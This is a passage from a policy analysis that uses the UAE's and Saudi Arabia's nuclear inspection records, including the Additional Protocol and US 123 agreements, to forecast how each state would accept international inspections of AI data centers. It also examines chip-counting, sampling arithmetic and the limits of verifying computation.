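| Fuel-cycle plans | Gave up enrichment and reprocessing | Wants to mine and enrich its own uranium | An AP would require Saudi Arabia to declare more and open more places |
| Rivalry with Iran | Criticizes Iran's limits on inspectors | Has said it would match an Iranian bomb | Wide inspection rights cost more to a state that wants to keep a weapons option |

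The comparison covers only two countries, which differ in four ways, so their outcomes cannot show which difference mattered. Any one of the four might explain the whole contrast, and so might the countries' attitudes to inspection.

Adding more countries would only partly solve this, because some of these circumstances are also choices. Saudi Arabia may want to enrich uranium because it has ore in the ground, in which case its fuel-cycle plans are largely a circumstance. Or it may want enrichment because it values a path toward a weapon, in which case the plans reflect its attitude to inspection. In the second case, an analyst who controlled for fuel-cycle plans would remove the attitude they were trying to measure.

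Ahmad, the researcher at King Saud University in Riyadh, leans toward explaining Saudi Arabia's position by its circumstances rather than by a settled attitude. He describes a CSA with an AP and no domestic fuel cycle as the region's "golden standard", and thinks Saudi Arabia will probably conclude an AP eventually. He says the difficulty is that the kingdom's plans for its own uranium bring extra obligations. The 2026 agreement did not bear out his 2024 prediction, but it moved Saudi Arabia some way toward the AP.

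A better test is to follow one government while its circumstances change. The UAE moved slowly and was lightly inspected until it wanted reactors, then accepted the widest standard terms within about a year of publishing its nuclear policy. Saudi Arabia gave up its SQP when its research reactor was almost ready, and accepted short-notice visits when an American nuclear program was on offer. Both governments changed their conduct when their needs changed, which counts against a simple version of the settled-attitude view, although it doesn't explain Saudi Arabia's long refusal of the AP itself.

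A narrower version of the view is easier to defend. Since 2008, the UAE has consistently accepted wide inspection rights and asked others to do the same. In the nuclear field, Saudi Arabia has consistently resisted visits to places it has not listed, especially when the rules do not bind everyone. Both patterns have lasted through changes in suppliers and American presidents, so they deserve some weight in a forecast.

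### What this view would predict for AI inspections

The predictions that follow are inferences from nuclear and chemical treaties. They do not rest on anything either government has said about data centers.

If this view is right, the UAE would probably accept AI compute inspections early and on broad terms, perhaps including visits to data centers it had not declared, and then urge its neighbors to do the same. It would do this even if it got little in return beyond a good reputation.

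Saudi Arabia would be more likely to admit inspectors to a fixed list of data centers than to let them search for others. It would also care a great deal about which other states had to admit them. Saudi officials could see a scheme like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would make chip imports depend on certified AI regulation, as another condition that states with the technology impose on states that need to buy it. A treaty that opened American and Chinese data centers on the same terms would avoid that objection. The best reason to think Saudi Arabia might join such a treaty is its early ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

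Even then, Saudi Arabia might sign years before the first visit, as it did with the CSA. The prediction for Saudi Arabia is also less certain than the one for the UAE, because in 2026 the kingdom accepted nuclear inspection terms that its delegates had seemed to rule out a year earlier.

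## The view that the records show what suppliers demanded

Both nuclear records may reflect what reactor suppliers demanded more than what the two governments preferred. On this view, a state accepts only the inspections that its supplier makes a condition of sale. The UAE accepted the Additional Protocol (AP) because the United States wanted it in return for nuclear technology. Saudi Arabia has no AP because the United States had stopped asking for one by the time the two countries signed an agreement. If so, a forecast about inspections of AI data centers should start with what the chip sellers demand.

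The Saudi research reactor fits this view well. An Argentine company worked on it while the old Small Quantities Protocol (SQP) still kept inspectors out. Argentina got a 123 agreement with the United States without being required to adopt the Additional Protocol (AP), according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), and the United States has been encouraging Argentina to do so ever since. A supplier that had not accepted the AP was unlikely to demand it of a customer, and Saudi Arabia did not volunteer to adopt it.

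Kuwait and Bahrain fit this view poorly, because both concluded an Additional Protocol with no reactor deal in prospect. The claim that states accepted no more than suppliers demanded is therefore too strong as a rule for the Gulf, though it could still be right about the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### What Washington asked for and what it got

*Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* (Nephew, 2026) traces the American demands to 2003 and 2004, when the Iranian and Libyan nuclear programs came to light. The United States then asked the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that lacked it. It also wanted every member to require buyers to have an Additional Protocol before any nuclear sale. The group adopted weaker terms, so the United States put the stricter ones into its own agreements.

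The UAE was the main example. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice signed a first 123 agreement with it in January 2009. The Obama administration took office days later and asked for changes, and the two governments signed again in May. The new agreement ruled out enrichment and reprocessing and required an AP, terms that people in the field call the "gold standard." The UAE bought its reactors from South Korea, but they contain US-patented technology, so American terms still mattered.

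The Saudi dates in this table come mainly from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | State | US position | What the buyer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | UAE | No 123 agreement yet | Gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its nuclear policy |
| January 2009 | UAE | Signed a first 123 agreement | Signed it too |
| April–May 2009 | UAE | Sought changes under a new president | Signed the AP in April and the revised 123 agreement in May |
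| 2008 | Saudi Arabia | Signed a nonbinding memorandum on cooperation | Stated its intent to buy fuel on the market instead of pursuing enrichment |
| 2012–2020 | Saudi Arabia | Sought a 123 agreement with an AP and limits on enrichment and reprocessing | Accepted neither condition, and said in 2019 that it wanted to enrich |
| 2021–2023 | Saudi Arabia | Still in dispute over the same conditions, and now also wanted ties with Israel | Signed no 123 agreement, but announced the end of its SQP |
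| November 2025 | Saudi Arabia | Told Congress that a bilateral agreement would replace the AP | Joined a declaration that made US companies its "partners of choice" |
| July 2026 | Saudi Arabia | Signed without an AP or an outright ban on enrichment | Accepted extra inspections at covered sites |

The UAE agreed to everything on the US list within about a year. But it renounced enrichment nine months before there was a 123 agreement to sign, and it had asked the IAEA for an Additional Protocol by February 2009. The dates don't show whether the UAE offered these things freely or knew what the United States had wanted since 2004 and met the demand in advance.

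Saudi Arabia's 2008 memorandum slightly supports the supplier view. Washington asked for a nonbinding statement about enrichment, and the kingdom provided one. The kingdom gave up nothing by doing so, and eleven years later a Saudi energy minister said the opposite.

### Section 1264 and the report of November 2025

Congress had tried to make the demand for an AP harder to drop. A president who wants Congress to review a 123 agreement must submit a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the legal nonproliferation criteria. Section 1264 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 bars the president from submitting that statement if the other country has not implemented an AP.

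The president can waive the bar by sending the relevant committees a report on how the deal would advance US security interests "and not contribute to the proliferation of nuclear weapons", and then waiting 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) quotes this wording and describes the report that President Donald Trump sent for Saudi Arabia around 24 November 2025, six days after he and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced that negotiations had ended. The waiting period ended in February 2026, but Trump did not send the agreement itself until August.

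The report argued that American involvement would keep a strategic competitor from gaining ground in the kingdom and restore US leadership in the reactor market. It added that a more reliable Saudi grid would help the United States because American forces have bases in the country. It claimed that the deal would "significantly reduce" the risk of proliferation and make the Saudi program more transparent. It promised the bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol.

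The Arms Control Association did not find this convincing, and the report does look thin on proliferation, since it did not explain how the substitute compared with the AP. But section 1264 requires only a report from the president. Congress gets no vote on whether the report is adequate and keeps only its existing power to block the 123 agreement itself. Saudi negotiators could see from the law that a willing president could drop the condition.

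Several people who had insisted on the AP have since changed their position. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt the AP and give up enrichment. As Secretary of State, he sent Trump the joint memorandum on a deal that requires neither. *U.S., Saudi Arabia Announce Nuclear Cooperation* (Davenport, 2025) reported that Senator Jim Risch, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, called for a gold standard agreement in November 2025. A year later he was assuring wavering Republicans that the safeguards were sufficient, according to the Associated Press story on WPXI.

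Energy Secretary Chris Wright now describes the AP as "one pathway" among several to rigorous standards. Salem (2026), in *Wright cites ‘strong non-proliferation protocols’ in Saudi 123 agreement before Congress*, interpreted this as a reference to Argentina and Brazil, which have 123 agreements but no AP. Both countries concluded those agreements shortly after the AP was created, and they already had a joint inspectorate through which they checked each other's material, whereas Saudi Arabia has no similar arrangement.

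### A demand that failed for more than a decade

One objection to this view is that Washington asked Saudi Arabia for years to adopt the AP, but Saudi Arabia did not, and Washington eventually changed its terms. If buyers accepted whatever their suppliers demanded, Saudi Arabia would have had an AP by about 2013.

The United States backed this demand by withholding the 123 agreement, and from fiscal 2020 to 2025 Congress also restricted Export-Import Bank support for nuclear sales to Saudi Arabia. The pressure had gaps, because the Department of Energy gave American companies seven authorizations between 2017 and 2019 to discuss and market nuclear technology there. In 2020, Congress's audit office still found no significant progress toward the agreement and blamed "persistent differences" over nonproliferation conditions.

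A defender of the supplier view can reply that a demand only works on a buyer who needs that particular seller. Saudi Arabia had other sellers, was valuable to Washington for reasons unrelated to reactors, and wanted to enrich uranium, though these points don't support the reply equally well.

By July 2024, Saudi Arabia had reportedly approved bids from Rosatom of Russia, the China National Nuclear Corporation, EDF of France and KEPCO of South Korea. Nephew writes that America's competitors refused to adopt its stricter terms, and that Russia and China kept winning contracts while the United States fell behind. He thinks generous financing explains at least part of their success. Jennifer Gordon, in the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, says the only question for years was whether the kingdom would work with the United States and its allies or turn to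 Russia or China.

The US has slightly fewer rival suppliers than it appears to. A South Korean reactor containing American technology might need US consent, so buying from KEPCO may not avoid the need for US approval. And if a Russian or Chinese reactor without an AP was good enough, it is odd that Saudi Arabia never bought one. It asked companies for marketing information in 2017, invited technical bids in May 2022, extended the deadline several times, and was still considering the bids in September 2026.

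The rivals may have been more useful to Riyadh as a threat than as suppliers. Competition is the first reason the November 2025 report gives for the deal, which suggests that the threat worked. In Arms Control Today's *Saudi Arabia's Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (2026), the nonproliferation analyst Sharon Squassoni concludes that Washington in effect "purchased exclusivity" with sensitive technology. Rival bidders therefore help explain why Washington gave way, but they are less useful for explaining why Riyadh held out for so long without buying from any of them.

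**Saudi Arabia's value to Washington.** The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026 (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026, *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East*). Researchers cited by the Congressional Research Service attributed more than 1,200 attacks on Saudi Arabia between February and May to Iran and groups it backs. Allison Minor, a former US National Security Council official, told the Atlantic Council that the war gave the nuclear talks "greater political urgency" because Washington wanted to reassure a partner that had begun to doubt US protection.

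That may well explain the timing of the signature. It can't explain why the United States gave up the AP, because the administration had told Congress of that decision three months before the war began. The broader point about Saudi Arabia's value still holds, since the November 2025 report had already mentioned the American bases. The NUS Middle East Institute's *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* also suggests that Washington saw the agreement as a way to keep Saudi Arabia aligned with it, and compares it with the nuclear aid that President Eisenhower offered developing countries during the Cold War.

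The same value also meant that the AP had to compete with other American aims. The Biden administration wanted Saudi Arabia to recognize Israel as part of the bargain. According to The New Republic, its proposed deal would also have required the kingdom to pursue nuclear cooperation only with the United States. A government can reject such a package over any single term, so the failure of those talks is weaker evidence about the AP than the earlier failures.

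Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment, which is a good explanation for its refusal of the gold standard as a whole but a poor one for its refusal of the Additional Protocol (AP). An AP lets the IAEA see more of a state's enrichment without forbidding it, and several states that enrich have one.

A state hoping to import enrichment technology had a reason to accept the AP. Since 2011, Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines have asked members to export such technology only to countries with an AP in force or, until then, with other suitable safeguards in cooperation with the IAEA. The guidelines are nonbinding, but they also apply to Russia and China, and the Arms Control Association notes that neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. By refusing the AP, the kingdom made it harder to get the enrichment technology it wanted from any supplier.

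Nephew offers a better reason for the refusal. The Obama administration stopped applying one enrichment rule to every partner and began judging each separately, partly because countries such as Vietnam would not accept the restriction. The Saudis, longtime partners of the United States, saw this as discrimination. They could more easily resist a demand that Washington had already waived for others, and their complaint matches what Saudi delegates have said publicly about unequal treatment. Nephew is writing mainly about enrichment, so extending the point to the AP requires a further inference.

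The reply therefore succeeds in part, because it supports a more modest claim, that a buyer accepts the lightest terms on which it can get what it wants from a supplier it is willing to use. That claim fits the UAE, which wanted reactors soon, had already decided to import its fuel and had no neighbor with a better deal to cite. It also fits the Saudi signature in 2026. But it takes each buyer's wants as given, and Saudi Arabia evidently wanted to avoid the AP badly enough to go without American reactors for more than a decade. Suppliers' demands do not explain that preference, so the explanation has to include something like a Saudi attitude to inspection.

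Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead*, goes further and argues that a kingdom with little interest in nuclear weapons would not resist the AP at all. Oman's lack of an AP shows that this does not hold for every state, but her argument is stronger for a state that has publicly threatened to match Iran.

### The UAE's right to ask for better terms

An Agreed Minute to the UAE's 123 agreement with the United States, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says the agreement's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States grants other countries in the Middle East. If the UAE asks, the United States must consult with it "regarding the possibility of amending" the agreement to provide equally favorable terms.

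Nephew and Homeland Security Newswire's *U.S.‑Saudi Nuclear Deal Invites Proliferation Risks … Unless Safeguards Are Written In* (2026) both describe this as a right to renegotiate, but the second passage obliges the United States only to discuss an amendment. The word "possibility" leaves it free to refuse one. Until the text changes, Washington can end nuclear cooperation if the UAE enriches or reprocesses on its own territory.

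The Saudi agreement looks like the kind of deal the clause covers, since it leaves a path to enrichment and doesn't require an AP. It is unclear from the quoted wording whether signing the agreement is enough to trigger the clause or whether the agreement must first take effect.

This makes it possible to test the two explanations against each other. If the UAE accepted wide inspections only because its supplier insisted, it should try to drop some of them once the supplier has given a neighbor easier terms. Keeping them would suggest that its own attitude played a larger part.

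The UAE appears to have made no public request to reopen its agreement. *טראמפ בצרות* (2026), a story on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, claims that the UAE is demanding to do so, but it quotes no Emirati official and ends with the question of whether Abu Dhabi will use its right. The story is not enough to show that the UAE has asked for anything.

In November, the UAE's nuclear regulator publicly restated the country's commitment to transparency and nonproliferation. The statement marked the IAEA's broader conclusion for 2025, the UAE's fourth in a row, according to the Khaleej Times' *UAE receives IAEA's highest nuclear transparency rating for fourth consecutive year* (2026). The conclusion covers a year that ended before the Saudi deal, so it does not show how the UAE has reacted to that deal. The regulator's statement is more relevant, though a government planning to reopen its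 terms would probably say the same in the meantime.

The test is also imperfect because the clause applies to the 123 agreement, whereas the AP is a separate agreement between the UAE and the IAEA. An Emirati request to enrich uranium would show that the UAE regretted one of its 2009 concessions, but if the AP stayed in force, the request would not show how the UAE viewed inspections. Only an attempt to suspend or weaken the AP would count strongly against an Emirati preference for openness.

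If the UAE does nothing, the supplier view could still explain it, because the UAE may soon buy more nuclear technology and so has a commercial reason to keep its good record, whatever it thinks of inspectors. Mondaq's *The UAE Nuclear Paradigm* reports that the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation, the company behind Barakah, is considering a tender that could double its reactor fleet. The company is also evaluating small reactors with the American-Japanese manufacturer GE Vernova Hitachi. The most informative outcome would be for the UAE to keep the AP after it had finished buying, which could be decades away.

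Mondaq also mentions "strategic positioning within the global nuclear fuel cycle" as a possible Emirati aim, but doesn't explain what that would involve. If it came to include enrichment, the UAE would have a practical reason to use the clause.

### If chip sellers set the terms

This part is all inference from reactors to chips. On the supplier view, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would admit AI inspectors if the companies that sell advanced chips, or the governments that license the sales, made inspection a condition of sale. They would accept only as much inspection as the condition required. Emirati goodwill toward the IAEA and Saudi reluctance would make little difference.

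The Saudi talks suggest that such a condition works only if the buyer has no other supplier. That is more likely with chips than with reactors, because many steps of chip production have only a few companies, by Belfield's count. An inspection condition on chips could therefore succeed where the demand for an AP failed, until another country began to sell comparable chips without inspections.

The seller must also keep demanding inspections. Section 1264 made an AP a legal requirement, but one report was enough to set that requirement aside. If a president could waive a US rule requiring AI inspections, Gulf governments would have good reason to wait for one willing to do so. The United States eased its controls on chip exports to the UAE in July 2026. If the supplier view is right, the UAE should be less willing to accept inspections where a purchase no longer depends on them.

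Concessions would also spread between neighbors. A state that had accepted inspectors in return for chips would want the same terms as soon as another Gulf state got chips without inspections, and it might ask in advance for a clause like the UAE's.

How long the inspections lasted would depend partly on what kind of agreement required them. A condition attached to a chip sale gives the seller leverage only while the buyer wants another shipment. The UAE's AP is harder to get out of, because even if the United States released the UAE from every promise in the 123 agreement, the UAE would still owe the IAEA access under the AP, an agreement to which the United States is not a party.

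## The view that data centers differ too much from reactors

An Additional Protocol (AP) is hard to leave, but accepting one helps predict whether a state would accept AI inspections only if AI inspectors would want roughly what nuclear inspectors want. On a third view, AI inspectors would want something different. A data center holds its customers' secrets, a foreign company often runs it, and inspectors care about its computations, which leave no material behind. A government could therefore host IAEA inspectors for decades and refuse AI inspectors without contradicting itself.

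This view is right about some kinds of inspection and wrong about others. The table lists five kinds of access that researchers have proposed. Their match with nuclear rights is an inference.

| What AI inspectors would get | Nearest nuclear right | UAE | Saudi Arabia | What the host would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration of sites and chip counts | Initial report and design information under a CSA | Accepted, fully in effect since 2017 | Accepted, fully in effect since 2025 | Locations, capacity and owners |
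| Visits to count chips | Ad hoc and routine inspections under a CSA | Accepted | Accepted | Floor plans, serial numbers and a view of the equipment |
| Seals, cameras or devices left in place | Seals and cameras under a CSA | Accepted, with monitoring at Barakah | Accepted, but its only reactor has no fuel yet | Movements of people and equipment, and data traffic with some devices |
| Checks on what the chips compute | Nothing close; environmental sampling comes nearest | Accepted at any location the IAEA names, within the AP's limits | Accepted at covered sites, once the 2026 agreement takes effect | Customers' work, software and perhaps whole AI models |
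| Visits to suspected undeclared sites | Complementary access under an AP | Accepted | Declined, which leaves only special inspections under the CSA | Potentially any building, including military ones |

Both governments have accepted declarations, counts and cameras in the nuclear field, so similar requests about chips would not be a new kind of demand. The two governments differ over inspections of undeclared sites. The comparison is weakest for checks on computation, because nuclear inspectors have never needed anything much like them.

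### Declaring chips and counting them

In Baker's outline of a chip accounting system, a state would tell an international body the location and unique identifier of each of its advanced AI chips, and would keep the list up to date. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start doing this immediately, and that the main obstacle was political. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

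Random sampling keeps the labor manageable. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus declares 500,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. That is two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling. If the operator has secretly sold 5,000 of them, or 1%, each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. Inspectors who check 300 chips have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing the fraud.

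Nuclear inspectors commonly use a more exact version of this reasoning: n = N(1 − b^(1/d)). Here n is the number of checks, N the number of items on the list, d the number that are missing or false, and b the accepted chance of missing all of them. With N at 500,000 and b at 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Missing or false chips | Share of the campus | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | About 150 |
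| 5,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 500 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 50 | 0.01% | About 29,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the size of the campus. If 1% of entries were false, inspectors would still need about 300 checks to catch the fraud on a campus twice as large. Small frauds take many checks to catch, so an agreement would have to specify how many missing chips matter.

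If each check took five minutes, five inspectors could finish 300 in a day and 3,000 in less than two weeks. Some nuclear inspections take at least as much work. A full stocktaking at a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for one or two weeks, according to an IAEA publication that Baker cites. The five minutes are an assumption, and removing a chip from a working server could take much longer. But data centers already remove chips routinely to replace faulty ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study in which operators replaced about 0.45% of their accelerators a year for this reason. At that rate, the illustrative campus would already replace about 2,250 chips a year.

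The worldwide inspection workload also looks manageable. In 2023, Baker assumed a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that required 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year in its stocktakings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a more realistic total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. With that total, Baker's formula gives only about 4,650 checks for a violation of 10,000 chips.

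### How an operator could cheat the count

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every fake chip they check. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly replaced equipment that had already left with dummy servers bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. If inspectors missed half the dummies they checked, the campus would need about 600 checks instead of 300 to catch a 1% fraud. It would be better to switch on each sampled chip and verify its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it.

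Inspectors who sample from the operator's list also cannot find chips that are missing from it. To find these, Baker proposes separate visits in which inspectors search rooms that supposedly contain no chips and watch the exits so that staff cannot move equipment ahead of them. The list itself may be inaccurate too. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are on a site today.

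Some methods would not require visits. The US government could name specific chips and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy. Or a chip could answer signals from servers at known locations, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, is developing the second method. They put its cost at under $1 million for the chip software and up to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Determined cheats could distort the delays, and the method does not work while chips are in transit.

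Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective, but the ratings are their own judgments and concern US export enforcement, not treaties. Scher and Thiergart were more skeptical in 2024 because they assumed that a government holding the chips would try to extract their secret keys. The optimistic rating seems reasonable against ordinary smugglers. If such methods spread, Gulf governments might face fewer requests for inspection visits, and their record with inspectors would matter less.

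### Devices left behind

The IAEA's cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved nuclear material between visits. Cameras in a data center could do the same for chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, which would record anyone who tampered with the first. They rate remote video as less reliable than a visit because an operator could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one.

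A camera pointed at a row of servers exposes little more than one pointed at a fuel pond. Other proposed devices would expose much more because they would handle the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all traffic between a data center and the outside world, so that inspectors could later check the operator's account against a record made at the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers sensors that measure power use and devices that intercept data passing between chips.

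Data taps could work with existing chips, but Baker and colleagues warn that operators will probably be able to get around them until researchers solve several open problems. A host would also have to trust that a tap did only what its designers claimed, which requires much more trust than a nuclear seal does. The Gulf states' acceptance of nuclear cameras is therefore good evidence that they would accept cameras in data centers, but weak evidence that they would accept data taps.

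### Why checking computation is intrusive

An inspector counting chips needs to learn their serial numbers, which are worth little to a competitor. But confirming what a chip computed requires evidence about code, data or an AI model, which are the assets the operator most wants to protect.

Past work is also harder to check in a data center than at a nuclear site. IAEA inspectors can take environmental swabs that reveal nuclear work long after it has stopped. A chip keeps no trace of earlier work unless someone arranged to record it, so AI inspectors would need recording equipment in place beforehand.

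Some methods reveal very little. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with undeclared work, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of that work.

Auditors could also estimate how much computing each customer buys. Avellar and Grunewald multiply a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the running time and the number of chips. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that speed. That is about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold that Belfield cites. The auditor could identify the provider's biggest customers without seeing their data. But the auditor could not tell from the total whether a customer trained a model or ran a finished one, and a customer could stay under the limit by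 using several providers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips instead. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions need to exchange much less with the outside. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with everything else. They would mostly check cables and network equipment, which is much closer to nuclear practice than reading code. However, the chips could no longer take part efficiently in large training runs, which would be a serious drawback for a government that wants to develop its own models.

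More direct checks require more trust. An inspector could rerun part of a declared job and compare the results, but only in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Cryptography may eventually remove some of the need for trust. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check which model produced an answer, with proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes. The method covers only inference (running a finished model), and it detects a substitute only if that substitute behaves very differently from the promised model. It might be useful to a customer, but an inspector could not use it to rule out secret training.

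*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring to detect active deception, and the researchers who proposed the scale consider that level not yet feasible. This is consistent with the "currently deployable" rating for ordinary visits, because visiting a building is much easier than ruling out deception by its operator.

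Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and staff interviews could be ready sooner than most of the technology. Both would require the host to let data center employees speak freely to foreign inspectors. Neither the UAE's nor Saudi Arabia's nuclear record shows whether the country would allow that.

### Finding data centers that nobody declared

The comparison between hidden centrifuge workshops and hidden data centers depends partly on how easy data centers are to find. A one-gigawatt campus would be very hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is Baker's low estimate of the number needed for a serious violation, so a small but dangerous site could escape notice.

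Chip sales can be traced, but not always to a particular building. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It matched only 15% of the total to particular sites, though it was looking only for large ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests also using customs records, financial data and electricity use, but notes that an operator could evade these methods with shell companies or by placing a data center inside a power plant.

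Inspectors would still have to follow up a lead with a visit, and the nuclear records of the UAE and Saudi Arabia differ most on the right to visit undeclared sites. The analogy between reactors and data centers is also fairly close on this point.

However, AI inspectors may need to search for hidden sites less often than nuclear inspectors do. Because so few companies make AI chips, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this tracking were complete, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began. Tracking new chips well could therefore reduce what Saudi Arabia would have to accept on the point it has resisted most. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not objections based on sovereignty, which are central to the Saudi case.

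### Secrets that belong to someone else

The risk of exposing customers' data and model weights is probably the best reason to doubt that nuclear experience applies to data centers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has most of what is needed to run the model. A stolen centrifuge design is also valuable, but the thief still has to build the machines. Inspectors might also see hospital records or a bank's files, whose owners never agreed to an inspection.

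One reply to this view is that states have let inspectors into nuclear sites that hold very serious secrets. Baker notes that states accepted cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs. American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' details. The IAEA says it knows of no substantiated leak of safeguards information, though it is judging its own record.

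This reply is convincing for a chip count, because managed access can hide screens and equipment while still letting inspectors read serial numbers. It fails for checks on computation, because hiding the computation would also hide what inspectors came to verify. Better cryptography might solve this problem, but there is no ready solution in nuclear practice.

Another problem is that a data center may serve a ministry, an army or an intelligence service alongside ordinary companies. If an agreement exempted the chips these government bodies use, the operator could move other work onto them, but without an exemption the government would have to show foreigners how much computing its security services use.

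Arms control offers a possible compromise. Under some nuclear treaties, monitors stayed at the edge of a site and checked what went in and out. AI inspectors could similarly count the chips delivered to a military hall and confirm that they remained there. This would be enough to enforce a rule against resale, but far too little to enforce one against dangerous training runs, because the inspectors would not learn what the chips were used for.

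### When the operator is foreign

The UAE could order Barakah's operator to admit inspectors because it licensed the plant. It could also order an American cloud company to admit them to a data center in Abu Dhabi, but it could not decrypt a customer's data if only the company or the customer held the keys. The host government's attitude to inspectors may therefore matter less than the attitudes of the operator and the US government.

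Wasil and colleagues make a related distinction. Some methods, such as counting chips, need the host state's permission. Others, such as using features built into the chips to report on their activity, need an agreement that includes the companies that design and make the hardware. A Gulf government's nuclear record is relevant to whether it would give permission, but has little bearing on whether such an agreement could be reached.

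Nuclear practice partly answers this objection. A comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) applies regardless of who owns the nuclear material, and the state uses its own laws to make companies comply. Foreign involvement can even widen access, as it did when Saudi Arabia accepted extra inspections, though only at covered sites. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement for buildings and chips. For encrypted work, the customer or the operator would also have to agree.

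### No kilogram of computing

AI inspectors have no unit of measurement as settled as the kilogram of plutonium is for nuclear inspectors. They could count chips, but a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. They could count operations, but engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer. They could also measure a model's dangerous abilities directly, but Scher and Thiergart considered that an immature science in 2024.

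The Small Quantities Protocol weights uranium by its enrichment, so even the nuclear unit is not entirely simple. Data center inspectors could similarly weight chips by speed, and would need only a table of chip types with a multiplier for each. US export controls already use a measure of total processing performance.

The harder problem is that the limit would keep moving, because the computing needed for a given AI ability falls every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point", the threshold below which a method of control stops working, and argue that detection of hidden sites would be the first method to reach it. Training across several small sites makes this worse. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small or medium-sized group that could take part in such training.

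Changing the threshold for AI inspections would also change what a host had agreed to. The UAE knew in 2009 roughly which places an AP would open to inspectors, since its terms have been stable since 1997. A state that accepted AI inspections above one threshold might find, a few years later, that a lower threshold covered many more of its buildings. A government could reasonably hesitate over such an agreement even if it did not object to inspectors.

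### The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers

The day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones attacked American data centers in the Gulf, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. The strikes started fires, and the water used to put them out caused further damage. Banking apps and corporate services failed across the region. More than six months later, one Amazon Web Services site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers in the UAE and Bahrain lost data permanently.

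Amazon confirmed that two of its data centers in the UAE were hit directly and that a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have completely destroyed Amazon's facility in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) also reported the claim, but Bahrain had not confirmed it when Daily Pakistan reported it.

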